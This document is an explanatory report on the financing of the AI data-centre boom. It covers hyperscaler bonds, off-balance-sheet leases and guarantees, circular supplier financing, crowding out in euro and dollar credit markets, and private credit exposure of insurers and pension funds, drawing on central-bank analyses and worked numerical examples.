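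Investors already demand higher yields from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, and the gap is widest on long bonds. The ECB thought this might mean that investors consider the ratings too generous. Another possible explanation is that hyperscalers are selling so many bonds that they have to offer higher yields to find buyers. Lagarde wrote that large-scale issuance had raised their borrowing costs in both dollars and euros. Both explanations are consistent with a wider gap on long bonds, so the gap is weak evidence that investors expect defaults.

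### Data centres off the balance sheet

In off-balance-sheet financing, a separate company, or vehicle, is set up to own one data centre. The vehicle borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds to build it. A hyperscaler signs a contract to rent the data centre, and the vehicle uses the rent to pay its lenders. Lichtenberg explained that, under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre goes into use. Puga and colleagues called such commitments "debt-like in economic terms".

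Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the standard example. Meta owns 20% of it and Blue Owl, a private credit firm, owns 80%, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), and it is financed with bonds that have a term of about 24 years. Lichtenberg reported that the bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%. Interest at that rate on the full $27 billion would be nearly $1.8 billion a year.

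The contract determines who loses if nobody needs the building. A tenant may be free to leave long before the vehicle has repaid its debt. To reassure lenders, the tenant can give a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. Suppose a vehicle built a data centre for €100, with €90 of debt and €10 from its owners, and the tenant guaranteed a value of €80. If the tenant leaves when the building is worth €60, the tenant pays €20, the lenders lose €10 and the owners lose their €10. Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost €30.

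Before the tenant left, its balance sheet would have shown no debt for that €20. The vehicle's lenders may not know how many similar guarantees the tenant has given to others, and all those guarantees would fall due in the same bad year.

Delays can also hurt lenders. Lagarde listed shortages of energy, chips and grid connections among the shocks that could put AI debt under pressure. If tenants start paying rent only when a data centre opens, a finished building waiting for electricity earns nothing while interest accumulates, even if demand for AI is strong.

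Three central banks have tried to add up the commitments.

| Central bank | Companies | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | Commitments outside the balance sheet | More than $4 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | The same companies without Anthropic | Leases not yet started, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | More than $3 trillion |
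| Bank of England | Hyperscalers | Debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees, backup facilities | Slightly more than $4 trillion |

A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay whether or not it wants the goods. The ECB and Bank of England totals are similar, but only the Bank of England's includes existing debt.

None of these totals is equivalent to the same amount of debt. The Federal Reserve warned that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, and Fed governor Michael Barr described them as a potential maximum, according to Lichtenberg. At 5% annual interest, a $100 payment due in ten years is worth about $61 today. The companies also get something for most of the payments, such as chips or computing power, and a guarantee costs nothing if the building keeps its value. Some of the promised payments would probably go to other companies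 on the list, as income.

The commitments still add leverage. If the low-debt firm in the table had also promised €40 in rent for data centres worth €40, it would have assets of €140 and debts of €60 once the buildings opened. If all its assets lost 30% of their value, its shareholders would lose 52.5%, compared with 37.5% without the leases. Its lenders would lose money if assets fell by more than 57%, though they had seemed safe up to a fall of 80%.

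Puga and colleagues expected this to happen gradually if earnings disappoint, with more of the debt appearing on balance sheets and credit ratings falling. Many of the leases will go onto balance sheets as the buildings open, even if AI does well. If earnings disappoint, companies would have these debts without the profits they expected to pay them with.

### Circular financing

In Vujčić's example of circular financing, the suppliers are chipmakers and cloud providers, and the customers are AI labs, which develop AI models. Suppliers have long financed their customers, as carmakers do when they lend to car buyers. This can make sense when the supplier knows the customer's business better than a bank does. But car buyers usually repay from wages unrelated to cars, whereas an AI lab has to repay from AI revenue.

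The IMF reviewed 14 such deals made since 2023. They included roughly $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of lending, and in return the recipients promised to buy $1.4 trillion of goods and services (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The funding equals about 68% of the promised purchases. At least $450 billion therefore has to come from paying customers or new investors, or more if some of the funding goes on wages and electricity.

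A deal with the same proportions shows what would happen if one customer failed. A chipmaker invests €30 in a lab, lenders provide €65, and the lab promises to buy €140 of chips. The lab spends €60 of the €95 it has raised on chips and the other €35 on running costs. Its own customers then switch to a cheaper model, and the lab fails.

The chipmaker's €30 stake is now worthless. The lenders seize the chips but can sell them for only €25, because many buyers have lost interest at the same time. They therefore lose €40 of the €65 they lent. The chipmaker also loses €80 of future sales that investors had expected, so its share price falls by more than the loss of the stake would explain. If the chipmaker had guaranteed the chips' resale value, it would also have to cover part of the lenders' loss.

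The damage can then reach lenders who never dealt with the lab. The seized chips add to the second-hand supply, which lowers the value of chips held as collateral for other loans. If the supplier is a cloud company that borrowed to build data centres for the lab, it is left with the debt and empty buildings. In Vamvakidis and Wu's shorter account of the same sequence, trouble at a company that receives investment lowers revenue forecasts and the value of the investors' stakes, which weakens the debt in those deals.

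According to a summary of the Federal Reserve's report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, chipmakers often help smaller companies borrow by guaranteeing a minimum resale value for the chips, and often buy shares in those companies too. The Federal Reserve concluded that chipmakers' exposure to a downturn may be much greater than their recorded liabilities.

Circular deals can distort a supplier's reported profits as well as its sales. Lichtenberg, citing a footnote in Box 3, noted that Alphabet and Amazon have recorded income from increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic. These gains provide no cash to repay lenders, and the companies will record losses if Anthropic's valuation falls.

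### Whether the hyperscalers' profits protect lenders

The largest borrowers are not much like the high-debt firm. Barr expected the recorded debt of the seven largest AI companies to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026, which is modest relative to their earnings and market value.

Hyperscalers can also cut their investment. Imagine one that generates €150 billion a year in operating cash flow, invests €170 billion and owes €120 billion. Its free cash flow is minus €20 billion. If AI disappoints and the company cuts investment to €60 billion, free cash flow rises to €90 billion, enough to repay the entire debt in 16 months. Its negative free cash flow is mostly a choice, so its bondholders have little reason to fear default.

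But its suppliers and builders would lose €110 billion of yearly sales, so the cut that protects the hyperscaler's lenders could ruin somebody else's. The companies most at risk have less to fall back on:

- An AI lab that spends more than it earns depends on new investment, which may dry up just when share prices fall. Its most valuable assets are its models and its staff, and lenders would struggle to sell either.
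- Smaller cloud firms, such as CoreWeave, rent out computing power from chips that they have largely bought on credit. They often depend on a few big customers and have no older, profitable business to pay the interest.
- A data-centre vehicle usually has one building and one tenant. It is about as safe as its lease while the lease lasts, and after that its lenders depend on any guarantee and on what the building would fetch.

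Investors seem to see the difference. The Bank of England reported wider credit spreads among lower-rated AI borrowers, according to EconoTimes.

The objection is therefore right about the hyperscalers' own bonds but much less persuasive about AI debt as a whole. Strong and weak borrowers are also hard to separate, because hyperscalers' leases and guarantees often allowed the weaker ones to borrow. Where those contracts are firm, the hyperscaler bears the losses and can afford them, but it has less room to cut spending in a bad year. The vehicle's lenders lose money where the contracts have gaps. Few outsiders have read enough of the contracts to know which is more common, and Barr warned that such opacity can make a sell-off worse.

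### From "moderate" in January to the November warning

In *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS Bulletin of 7 January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged that the risks to the economy and to financial stability "appear moderate". They already expected companies to move from paying out of cash flow to borrowing, with private credit playing a rapidly growing part. Their views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

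The boom was also smaller when Aldasoro and colleagues measured it. They calculated that US spending on data centres and factories for computing equipment equalled about 1% of GDP by mid-2025.

The ECB's assessment depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. It saw a sign of tension in share prices, which implied much more optimism than debt prices did. If shareholders are right about future profits, lenders have a large buffer against losses and should accept a small spread. Lenders who are less optimistic may be more realistic. However, the gap does not prove that either group is wrong, because shareholders gain from an uncertain but possibly enormous success and lenders do not.

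Much of the anticipated borrowing has since happened. Most hyperscalers' free cash flow has turned negative, and their off-balance-sheet obligations have grown faster than their recorded debt, according to a speech by Barr reported in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The BIS had become more concerned by June, when its annual report treated circular deals as a systemic risk. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), another BIS Bulletin, found in October that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were funding a rising share of AI investment.

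In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 contacts at banks, funds and advisory firms, 87% named AI as a major risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May, Lichtenberg reported. The sample is small, and the survey measures worry rather than losses.

Damage was still limited in late November. The Bank of England found little effect on wider markets since July and considered the UK financial system resilient. Lagarde wrote that the euro area's exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now" and that a shock would probably reach it mainly through falling share prices and market contagion. Even large defaults among American AI borrowers would therefore cause fairly small direct losses for European lenders, but they could do more harm by leading investors to charge other companies more to borrow.

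## How AI borrowing reaches other companies' credit

The hypothetical machine-tool maker in Stuttgart has nothing to do with AI, but it sells its bonds to many of the same investors as Alphabet and Amazon. AI borrowing could raise the company's borrowing costs in three ways. New bonds from technology companies could compete with its own for buyers. Ordinary bond funds could come to hold so much AI debt that bad news about AI moves the whole corporate bond market. And a shock could make investors less willing to take risks of any kind, so they charge every company more.

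Competition for bond buyers hurts other companies during the boom, while technology companies are borrowing heavily. If the boom ended and technology companies stopped building, they would sell fewer new bonds. This would ease that competition for the Stuttgart company just when nervous investors were hurting it, so adding up the worst case for each mechanism would overstate the danger.

### Competition for the same buyers

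Crowding out happens when one group's borrowing raises costs or reduces funds for other borrowers. Suppose investors have €10 billion to put into new corporate bonds this month, companies want to borrow that much, and a technology company then asks for another €3 billion. Yields have to rise until some companies decide not to borrow or investors find more money. If a slightly higher yield attracts enough savings from bank deposits or from abroad, other companies will hardly notice. Otherwise, they will have to pay more to borrow even though their own businesses haven't changed.

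Duquerroy, Furtuna and two ECB colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *Big tech, big debt*, a post on the ECB's blog on 31 August that gives their own views. They studied the euro bonds of five hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon and Alphabet had sold more euro bonds in 2026 than any other non-financial company. Amazon's first euro bond sale, in March, raised €14.5 billion and set a record for the market, according to Morningstar's *How Amazon and Alphabet Are Borrowing Billions in Europe for AI*.

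The hyperscalers' share of the market varies widely depending on what one counts. The last figure in the table comes from *Don't fear the Reverse Yankees*, in the trade publication GlobalCapital. A reverse Yankee is a bond that an American company sells in a foreign currency.

| What is counted | Hyperscalers' share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Euro corporate bonds in the main indices | Slightly over 1% (about €40 billion) | Duquerroy and colleagues |
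| New euro bonds from non-financial companies | Just under 10% | Duquerroy and colleagues |
| Growth in euro area investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds, year to March 2026 | 15% | Duquerroy and colleagues |
| Euro bonds that US companies sold in 2026 | 28% (€23.5 billion of €83.7 billion) | GlobalCapital |

The figures for new bonds and new holdings matter most for crowding out, because a company selling a bond competes for money that investors have not yet invested. By these measures, the hyperscalers are already serious competitors, even though they owe only about 1% of the debt in the indices.

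Other companies do not seem to have suffered so far. Duquerroy and colleagues looked at cover ratios, which divide investors' orders for a new bond by the amount on sale, so orders of €3 billion for a €1 billion bond give a ratio of 3. Ratios for hyperscalers' bonds began to slip after mid-2026, while those for euro area companies stayed high and hardly changed. Credit spreads rose for hyperscalers as they announced more investment and more bonds, but were stable for other companies up to 20 August. Investors apparently demanded higher spreads only from the hyperscalers, because of their heavy borrowing.

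The stable spreads are better evidence than the cover ratios, which tend to overstate demand. Investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, and the ratios leave out any company that postponed its sale. Some European companies reportedly chose days when no hyperscaler was selling. That is easy when hyperscalers sell a few times a year, but it would be much harder if they sold every week. GlobalCapital also concluded that European companies had little reason yet to worry, but it relied partly on the same cover ratios, so its conclusion is not fully independent support.

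The dollar market may give some idea of what larger volumes would do. Hyperscalers make up nearly 5% of the investment-grade dollar bond index and 1.2% of the euro one, according to an August article by the bond manager PIMCO that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Their net supply in 2026 (new bonds minus repayments) had reached $120 billion in the dollar index and €22 billion in the euro one.

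PIMCO's *The AI Split Between US Dollar and Euro Investment Grade* compares how dollar and euro investment-grade bonds performed during the year. The dollar index generally did better without its hyperscalers, so much of the strain fell on the hyperscalers' own bonds. But the euro index did slightly better than even the dollar index without hyperscalers. PIMCO thought company risks alone could not easily explain the gap between the two markets and saw signs that buyers of dollar bonds were tiring. This is only a hint that heavy AI borrowing has raised other American companies' borrowing costs, because the gap was modest and the two markets differ in many other ways.

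AI borrowing could also raise every company's borrowing costs without widening credit spreads. This would happen if it pushed up government and corporate yields equally, because the spread is the difference between them. Duquerroy and colleagues mentioned reports that AI companies' demand for long-term funding had helped to push up inflation-adjusted long-term yields in the US, but they saw no sign of this in the euro area.

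The effect of AI borrowing on other companies' credit depends largely on whether other large borrowers borrow less. Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers and related sectors to raise about $400 billion in the US investment-grade market in 2026, up from $170 billion in 2025 and $44 billion in 2024, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*. Banks were likely to borrow less in the same period because new rules let them hold less capital. That would free some investors' money for technology bonds without taking it from industrial companies.

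Duquerroy and colleagues did not estimate how much hyperscalers might raise other companies' borrowing costs. They called the effects limited "for the time being" and warned that this could be only the start of a much larger wave of borrowing. Euro bonds make up nearly a tenth of the hyperscalers' outstanding bonds. If the companies borrowed a hypothetical $500 billion more and kept to that proportion, their euro debt would roughly double, but it would be only 2% or 3% of the euro market, about half their current share of the dollar market. The hyperscalers would have to borrow a lot more, or borrow a larger share in euros, for European companies to face what American ones face now.

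### What ordinary bond funds hold

A bond index weights each company by how much debt it has outstanding. If a company doubles its debt, its weight roughly doubles, and the funds that track the index have to lend it more. This happens even if investors think the borrowing is unwise, whereas a company's weight in a stock index rises when investors value it more highly.

An index fund that receives no new money has to sell other bonds to buy hyperscalers' bonds. If the hyperscalers' weight in the index rose from 1% to 3%, the fund would sell about 2% of its holding in every other company. Duquerroy and colleagues warned that such mechanical selling could add to the pressure on other companies' bonds.

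The amounts are still small. A saver with €10,000 in a fund that tracks the euro index has about €120 in hyperscalers' bonds and would lose €12 if those bonds fell by a tenth. The same fall would take nearly $50 from a saver with $10,000 in a dollar fund. Either loss is far smaller than what the saver could lose on AI shares.

AI companies' bonds gain share faster in smaller markets. Recent bonds from Alphabet and Amazon make up around 3.5% of the Swiss corporate index, Morningstar reported. Alphabet had become the seventh-largest borrower in an index of non-financial euro bonds and the fourth-largest in a sterling corporate index, according to Metrobank's *AI debt sales reshape global corporate bond markets*.

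Investors in long-term bonds are also more exposed than the 1.2% average suggests. *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), Box 4 of the ECB's November Review, explains that hyperscalers sell longer bonds than other companies do, so their share of long-dated euro corporate bonds has risen quickly. A few companies account for that share. The same bad news also causes larger losses on long bonds, because their duration is higher.

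Insurers and pension funds have promised payments that may be decades away, and they buy long-dated bonds because the value of these bonds rises and falls with the value of those promises. Euro area non-banks already hold more than half of all long-dated euro area government bonds, according to the ECB's May Review (2026). In Box 4, the ECB cited early evidence that insurers and pension funds were "modestly overweighting" hyperscalers' bonds, meaning that they held more of them than index weights imply. It warned that this could crowd out other borrowers over time.

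Which borrowers lose out depends on what these investors would otherwise have bought. Duquerroy and colleagues thought long, highly rated technology bonds might look like an alternative to some safe-haven assets. If an insurer buys a 20-year Alphabet bond instead of a government bond, the government loses a buyer but the Stuttgart company does not. European companies sell few very long bonds, which probably protects most of them from this form of crowding out.

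The ECB also warned in Box 4 that the hyperscalers' growing weight ties euro credit spreads more closely to US share prices. A fall in AI shares could then spread to European credit, leaving savers who own both US shares and euro bonds with less protection than they expected. At present, index weights alone explain only a weak link. If hyperscalers make up 1.2% of an index and their spreads widen by one percentage point, the average spread rises by only about 0.012 points. A strong link would have to come from the long-dated part of the market, or from investors selling other companies' bonds when AI shares fall.

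Index weights can also understate AI risk because different companies may depend on the same revenue. The Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX* cites Barclays analysts who add the debt of Meta's Hyperion data centre to the $55 billion of bonds that Meta itself had sold over the past year. An electricity company that borrows to build power stations for data centres now depends on AI for some of its income, but indices class it as a utility, which investors usually consider safe.

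### When investors want less risk of any kind

The Stuttgart company's credit spread compensates lenders for more than the losses they expect from default. Suppose the company has a 0.5% chance of defaulting in any year, and its lenders would lose 60% of their money if it did. Their expected loss is 0.3% a year (0.5% × 60%). If the spread is 1.2 points, the remaining 0.9 points compensates them for uncertainty and for holding a bond that may be hard to sell. If frightened investors want twice that compensation, the spread rises to 2.1 points, even though the company is as likely to repay as before.

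The company pays no more on its existing bonds than before. But if a €50 million bond falls due, replacing it at a spread 0.9 percentage points higher costs an extra €450,000 a year. Many companies can put off borrowing during a scare that lasts a few weeks, so it hurts only those that have to borrow then, but a scare that lasts two years affects nearly every company with debt to replace.

Credit spreads are compressed when they are unusually small, often with little difference between what safe and risky companies pay to borrow. Compressed spreads have more room to widen. Box 2 of the ECB's November Review covers the unwinding of this compression and what it would mean for market prices in the euro area.

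Compression makes losses more likely because investors earn less to set against them. With a duration of 7, a spread one percentage point wider costs about 7% of a bond's price. If the spread was 0.8 points to begin with, the investor has lost almost nine years' worth of the extra return that was the reason for buying a corporate bond instead of a government one. A simple division gives the widening that would wipe out one year's extra return:

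break-even widening ≈ spread / duration

For a duration of 7, the answer is about 0.11 points if the spread is 0.8 points and about 0.29 points if the spread is 2 points.

Compressed spreads can widen very quickly. US spreads had been at their lowest in nearly two decades before the US government announced new tariffs in spring 2025. They then widened to 120 basis points (1.2 percentage points) for investment-grade companies and 461 for riskier ones, according to the ECB. In *Challenges to the resilience of US corporate bond spreads*, Domenech Palacios and Jančoková (2025) attributed the earlier compression largely to investors' strong appetite for risk and a shift in borrowing towards higher-quality companies. They thought companies that had to replace old debt at high interest rates were especially vulnerable.

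The tariffs threatened profits across the whole economy, whereas bad news about AI would at first threaten profits at far fewer companies. Spreads also narrowed again within months. The episode is therefore good evidence that spreads can jump, but weaker evidence that an AI slump would make them jump or keep them wide long enough to hurt companies like the one in Stuttgart.

The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* links narrow spreads to companies' ample cash, high forecast earnings and low projected default rates, so they are not necessarily a sign of complacency. It also attributes much of their recent fall to a smaller liquidity premium, the part of a spread that compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell. Liquidity tends to disappear in a panic, so a smaller premium may be less reassuring than strong earnings.

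Some of the compression in spreads has more to do with government borrowing than with companies. BIS's *Compressed credit spreads and the quest for a risk-free rate* explains that the size of a spread depends on the safe rate used for comparison. For example, a company's bond might yield 4% when a government bond yields 2.7% and the swap rate, a market interest rate that does not depend on the supply of government bonds, is 2.5%. If the government borrows more and its yield rises to 3.1%, the company's spread over government bonds shrinks from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9, even though investors see the company as no less risky. Its spread over the swap rate stays at 1.5 points. Bad news about AI would not reverse this kind of compression.

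Investors may also expect central banks to step in. Spreads fell markedly after the ECB announced in March 2016 that it would buy corporate bonds. SUERF's *The liquidity promise of QE* argues that such gains last after a central bank withdraws, because investors expect it to return in the next crisis. The 2016 programme covered companies incorporated in the euro area, so a similar one would help the Stuttgart company more than Alphabet. But a central bank would find it awkward to buy bonds while raising interest rates, and investors who count on a rescue may be taking more risk because of it.

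### Whether technology bonds make portfolios safer

The hyperscalers have also improved the euro bond market. Duquerroy and colleagues credited them with adding longer maturities, higher-rated debt and more exposure to technology. Most euro area companies are rated between A and BBB, while hyperscalers are often rated AA- or better. Technology's weight in euro area indices is about a third of its weight in comparable American ones. The hyperscalers' deals also showed that Europe's bond market can handle very large sales, though borrowers used to consider it too shallow for them. This may help a European company that wants to borrow €5 billion.

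Investors were already buying American companies' bonds to diversify before the AI wave reached its present size. In September 2025, The Star's *From Alphabet to Visa, US giants drive euro-denominated bond surge* quoted Christian Hantel of the asset manager Vontobel, who said that such bonds let investors move a little away from their European holdings. US companies already made up nearly 19% of one large fund of euro corporate bonds, a larger share than companies from any other country except France. Giulio Baratta of BNP Paribas said the market had absorbed the bonds well. Metrobank noted that BNP Paribas had led deals for Alphabet and Amazon, which gave the bank an interest in saying this. Baratta also said that the companies were mostly keeping the money in the currency they had raised. If they spend it on European data centres, some of what European savers lend stays in Europe.

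High ratings usually help a bond in a slump, because investors move from riskier bonds to safer ones. But Duquerroy and colleagues cautioned that hyperscalers' ratings may depend on assumptions about future revenue and debt that turn out to be wrong. More importantly, how well hyperscalers' bonds protect a portfolio depends on where the slump starts. The table uses invented spread changes for a Stuttgart bond with a duration of 5 and a hyperscaler's bond with a duration of 12, and leaves out any change in safe yields.

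| | Stuttgart bond | Hyperscaler's bond |
|---|---|---|
| European industrial recession: spread widens by | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |
| Loss in that recession | 7.5% | 3.6% |
| AI slump: spread widens by | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Loss in that slump | 2.5% | 12% |

A fund that moved a tenth of its money from Stuttgart bonds to hyperscalers' bonds would lose 7.1% instead of 7.5% in the recession, and about 3.5% instead of 2.5% in the AI slump. The switch could make sense for a fund that already owns a lot of European industry and few American shares. But a saver whose pension is mostly in a world share fund already has a large bet on the same few technology companies, and the switch would add to that bet using the part of the portfolio meant to be safe.

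## Private credit, insurers and pension funds, and the comparison with subprime mortgages

Many of the loans that pay for AI data centres come from private credit funds, which lend to companies directly rather than through banks or public bond markets. Unlike a hyperscaler's bonds, these loans never trade, so they have no market price that would fall when investors begin to doubt the borrower. Insurers and pension funds supply most of the money in private credit funds, so people with pensions and life insurance policies could bear some of any losses.

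American subprime mortgages, the home loans to people with weak credit records that set off the financial crisis of 2007–08, also grew rapidly and carried risks that outsiders struggled to see. The ECB published its own comparison with private credit in a special feature of the May 2026 Review, *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area financial stability*. In it, Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026) concluded that private credit alone was unlikely to threaten the euro area's financial system "at present", but warned that this could change if private credit came to finance much of the AI boom.

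### How a private credit fund works

Private credit fund managers ask investors to commit money, often for eight to ten years, and collect it only when they have found companies to lend to. Cera and colleagues calculate that insurers and pension funds supplied 70% of the money invested in these funds worldwide between January 2017 and May 2026.

The borrowers are typically mid-sized companies without a credit rating. Many of the loans finance takeovers by private equity firms, which buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. A company can get such a loan faster than it could sell a bond, with more flexible terms and less disclosure. In return, it pays a higher interest rate, which moves with market rates.

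A rise in interest rates can quickly weaken a sound company that borrows at a floating rate. Suppose a company earns €6 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation, and owes €50 million at 9%. It pays €4.5 million in interest, which leaves €1.5 million for tax and new machines. If market rates rise by three percentage points, its interest bill reaches €6 million and nothing is left. Cera and colleagues found that euro area companies with private credit, and those that relied on other risky debt, had become less able to pay interest out of their earnings in recent years, while companies that borrowed from banks had not.

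Because the loans rarely change hands, the manager has to estimate what they are worth, normally every quarter. For example, a €100 loan might pay 9% a year and have five years to run. A manager who thinks a new lender would demand 10% for the same risk would value it at about €96, while one who thinks 12% is more realistic would value it at about €89. Both could defend their figure, and there is no market price to check it against.

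Losses can also appear late because lender and borrower can agree to postpone them. If a company can't pay 10% interest on a €100 loan, the fund may add the interest to the debt instead of declaring a default. After three years the company owes €133, and the fund has recorded €33 of income without receiving any cash. If the company then fails and the lender recovers €70, the fund has to write off €63, more than twice the €30 of cash it has lost.

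A lender is sometimes right to wait, since a company with a temporary problem may recover and repay in full, while a forced sale would lock in a loss. But outsiders can't easily tell a patient lender from one hiding a bad loan. Cera and colleagues pointed to the failures of First Brands, an American car-parts maker, and Tricolor, which lent to car buyers with poor credit. Fraud may have played a part in both failures, but they showed how much debt a company can build up before its lenders notice.

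### How the funds came to finance data centres

Hyperscalers have borrowed mostly by selling bonds, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Private credit funds are useful when a hyperscaler wants a separate company to own the data centre and owe the debt, as with Meta's Hyperion. Such a loan depends on one building and one lease, and its terms may take months to negotiate, which is easier with a few large lenders than with hundreds of bondholders. The lenders can charge more than the hyperscaler would pay on its own bonds, while the rent still comes from one of the world's richest companies.

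The loans also suit insurers and pension funds, which want long-term assets to match their long-term promises. Torsten Slok (2026) argued in a paper for the ECB's Sintra forum that this makes AI financing more stable than in earlier booms that relied on banks. A pension fund with a 20-year horizon is a better lender to a 20-year data centre, he wrote, than a bank whose depositors can withdraw overnight. Slok is chief economist of Apollo, a large private credit manager, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His point about withdrawals is sound, but it doesn't make the loans safer, because lenders with long horizons can still lose money if the tenant leaves or the chips become outdated too soon.

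Cera and colleagues cited market estimates that data centres would need $3 trillion over the next few years, up to 30% of which could come from private credit. That would be up to $900 billion, almost two-thirds of the size of the US private credit market at the end of 2024. In the third quarter of 2025, private credit funds had only €508 billion that investors worldwide had promised and the funds had not yet lent. To lend $900 billion, they would therefore have to raise a lot of new money from insurers, pension funds and other investors.

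Private credit funds can lose money whether AI succeeds or fails, because they have lent heavily to software companies and have also lent to data centres. In early 2026, rapid improvements in AI models made investors fear that AI would replace some of those software companies' products. Adrian (2026) considered it healthy that markets distinguished between winners and losers, with chipmakers' shares staying strong while parts of the software industry sold off. But if AI thrives, a fund collects only the agreed interest on its data-centre loans, which may not make up for its losses on software. If AI disappoints, the software loans may recover, but the data-centre loans are in danger.

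### What the ECB's stress exercise tested

In the table, exposure means money in private credit funds, loans to those funds and, for insurers, loans made directly to companies.

| | Exposure to private credit | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | about €211 billion | 2.3% |
| Pension funds | about €52 billion | 1.4% |
| Banks | €62.5 billion | 0.2% |

Cera and colleagues gave no figure for investment funds as a group, but they counted the shares and risky bonds that insurers and pension funds own through such funds. They found much higher exposures in Germany, France and the Netherlands than elsewhere. A few large institutions hold most of banks' and insurers' private credit, so the averages can be misleading. For example, if nine of ten equal-sized insurers had 1% of their assets in private credit and the tenth had 14%, the average would be 2.3%.

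The exercise had three parts, each of which added to the losses from the one before. High-yield bonds come from companies that rating agencies consider risky. Banks arrange leveraged loans to similar companies and then sell the loans to investors.

| Part of the exercise | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Defaults in private credit | 10% of loans default and lenders lose half of each. For software companies, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
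| Software defaults in other risky debt | The same software losses on leveraged loans and high-yield bonds |
| Market reaction | Shares fall by 30% and high-yield bonds by 25% |

These assumptions imply a loss of 5% on ordinary private credit loans (10% × 50%) and 24% on software loans (30% × 80%). Private credit makes up 1.4% of pension funds' assets, so even if all of those loans were to software companies, the funds would lose about 0.3% of their assets (24% × 1.4%). On the same basis, insurers would lose less than 0.6%.

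The market reaction caused by far the largest losses. Banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity in the exercise, largely because a private credit fund has to repay its bank before its investors get anything. Insurers lost the most in euros, and pension funds lost the most relative to their assets, mainly because both own a lot of shares.

The feature gives the size of these losses only in a chart, and newspapers reported larger numbers than those in its text. Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone* put pension funds' losses at 5–6% of total assets. FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says* put them at over 5%, and insurers' losses at more than €300 billion. These figures are plausible. A pension fund with 17% of its assets in shares would lose about 5% of its assets if share prices fell 30%. The exposures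 in the table also imply total assets of about €3.7 trillion for pension funds and €9.2 trillion for insurers. Pension funds would therefore lose around €200 billion, which is less than insurers would lose in euros but more relative to assets, as the text says. However, the 5–6% is pension funds' loss from the entire exercise, not from private credit alone.

The estimates could be too high, because insurers' shareholdings may include stakes in their own subsidiaries and because customers bear the investment losses on some policies. They could also be too low, because Cera and colleagues assumed that safer corporate bonds and other assets outside the exercise kept their prices. Insurers and pension funds own large amounts of those bonds. If credit spreads on them widened by half a percentage point, bonds with a duration of 7 would lose another 3.5%.

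A bigger limitation is that the exercise doesn't explain why defaults in a fairly small market would make shares fall by 30%. Cera and colleagues included the fall as an unlikely but severe assumption. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that private credit could start a crash, but it gives a useful idea of what a crash would cost if something else started it. Disappointment about AI could easily start one, and European pension savers would then have much more to fear from their shares than from private loans.

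Cera and colleagues thought insurers and pension funds were generally well placed to absorb such losses, since they can usually wait for prices to recover, although their members and customers may not be able to. In the Netherlands, which has much of the euro area's pension money, a reform is tying pensions more closely to investment returns, so a fall in share prices would affect members more directly than before.

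### How far the subprime comparison holds

US private credit totalled about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, close to the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006. But the American economy had more than doubled in dollar terms between those years, so private credit equalled 4.7% of GDP in 2024, compared with 10.9% for subprime in 2006. Cera and colleagues described the subprime share as "nearly twice as big", though their figures make it 2.3 times as big.

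The ECB's conclusion was mostly reassuring. Private credit funds borrow little, most of their money is long-term and their investors can't all withdraw it at once. Euro area banks have lent far less to private credit than they once had at stake in subprime mortgages, and they now have more capital and cash. The ECB's main reservation was about the market's growth. If private credit provided $900 billion for AI and nothing else changed, the US private credit market would reach $2.3 trillion, or 7.7% of 2024 GDP, still well below the share of GDP that subprime reached.

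Size is a poor guide to danger, however. If half of all subprime mortgages had defaulted and lenders had lost half of each, the loss would have been $375 billion, or 2.7% of US GDP. American shares lost several trillion dollars after 2000, yet the recession was mild. Subprime losses did much more harm because the owners of the mortgages had borrowed heavily, had to keep renewing their loans and didn't know which other owners had lost money. Whether private credit has the same weaknesses is therefore a better test of the comparison than its size.

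Leverage is much lower now than in 2007, at least within the funds. Some Wall Street firms then had around $30 of assets for every dollar of their own, so a fall of 3% or 4% in the value of those assets was enough to ruin them. Cera and colleagues cited average leverage of about 30% for American private credit funds and 40% for European ones. If 30% means that a fund borrows $30 for every $100 from its investors, a 10% loss on its loans costs the investors 13%. The fund's lenders lose nothing until the loans have lost about 77% of their value.

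But the companies that borrow from the fund have debts too, and so may its investors. An insurer owes most of its assets to its customers. The insurer in the earlier example has 14% of its assets in private credit. If it has €10 of its own money for every €100 of assets, a 13% loss on its private credit would cost it about €1.80, or nearly a fifth of its own money. That would weaken the insurer but not ruin it. No regulator sees all of this borrowing at once, so low leverage in the funds is only partly reassuring.

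The biggest difference between private credit and subprime mortgages is short-term funding. In 2007 many owners of mortgage securities had bought them with loans that lasted days or weeks. When lenders refused to renew the loans, the owners had to sell for whatever price they could get. A traditional private credit fund doesn't let investors withdraw early, so bad news can't set off the same rush to sell.

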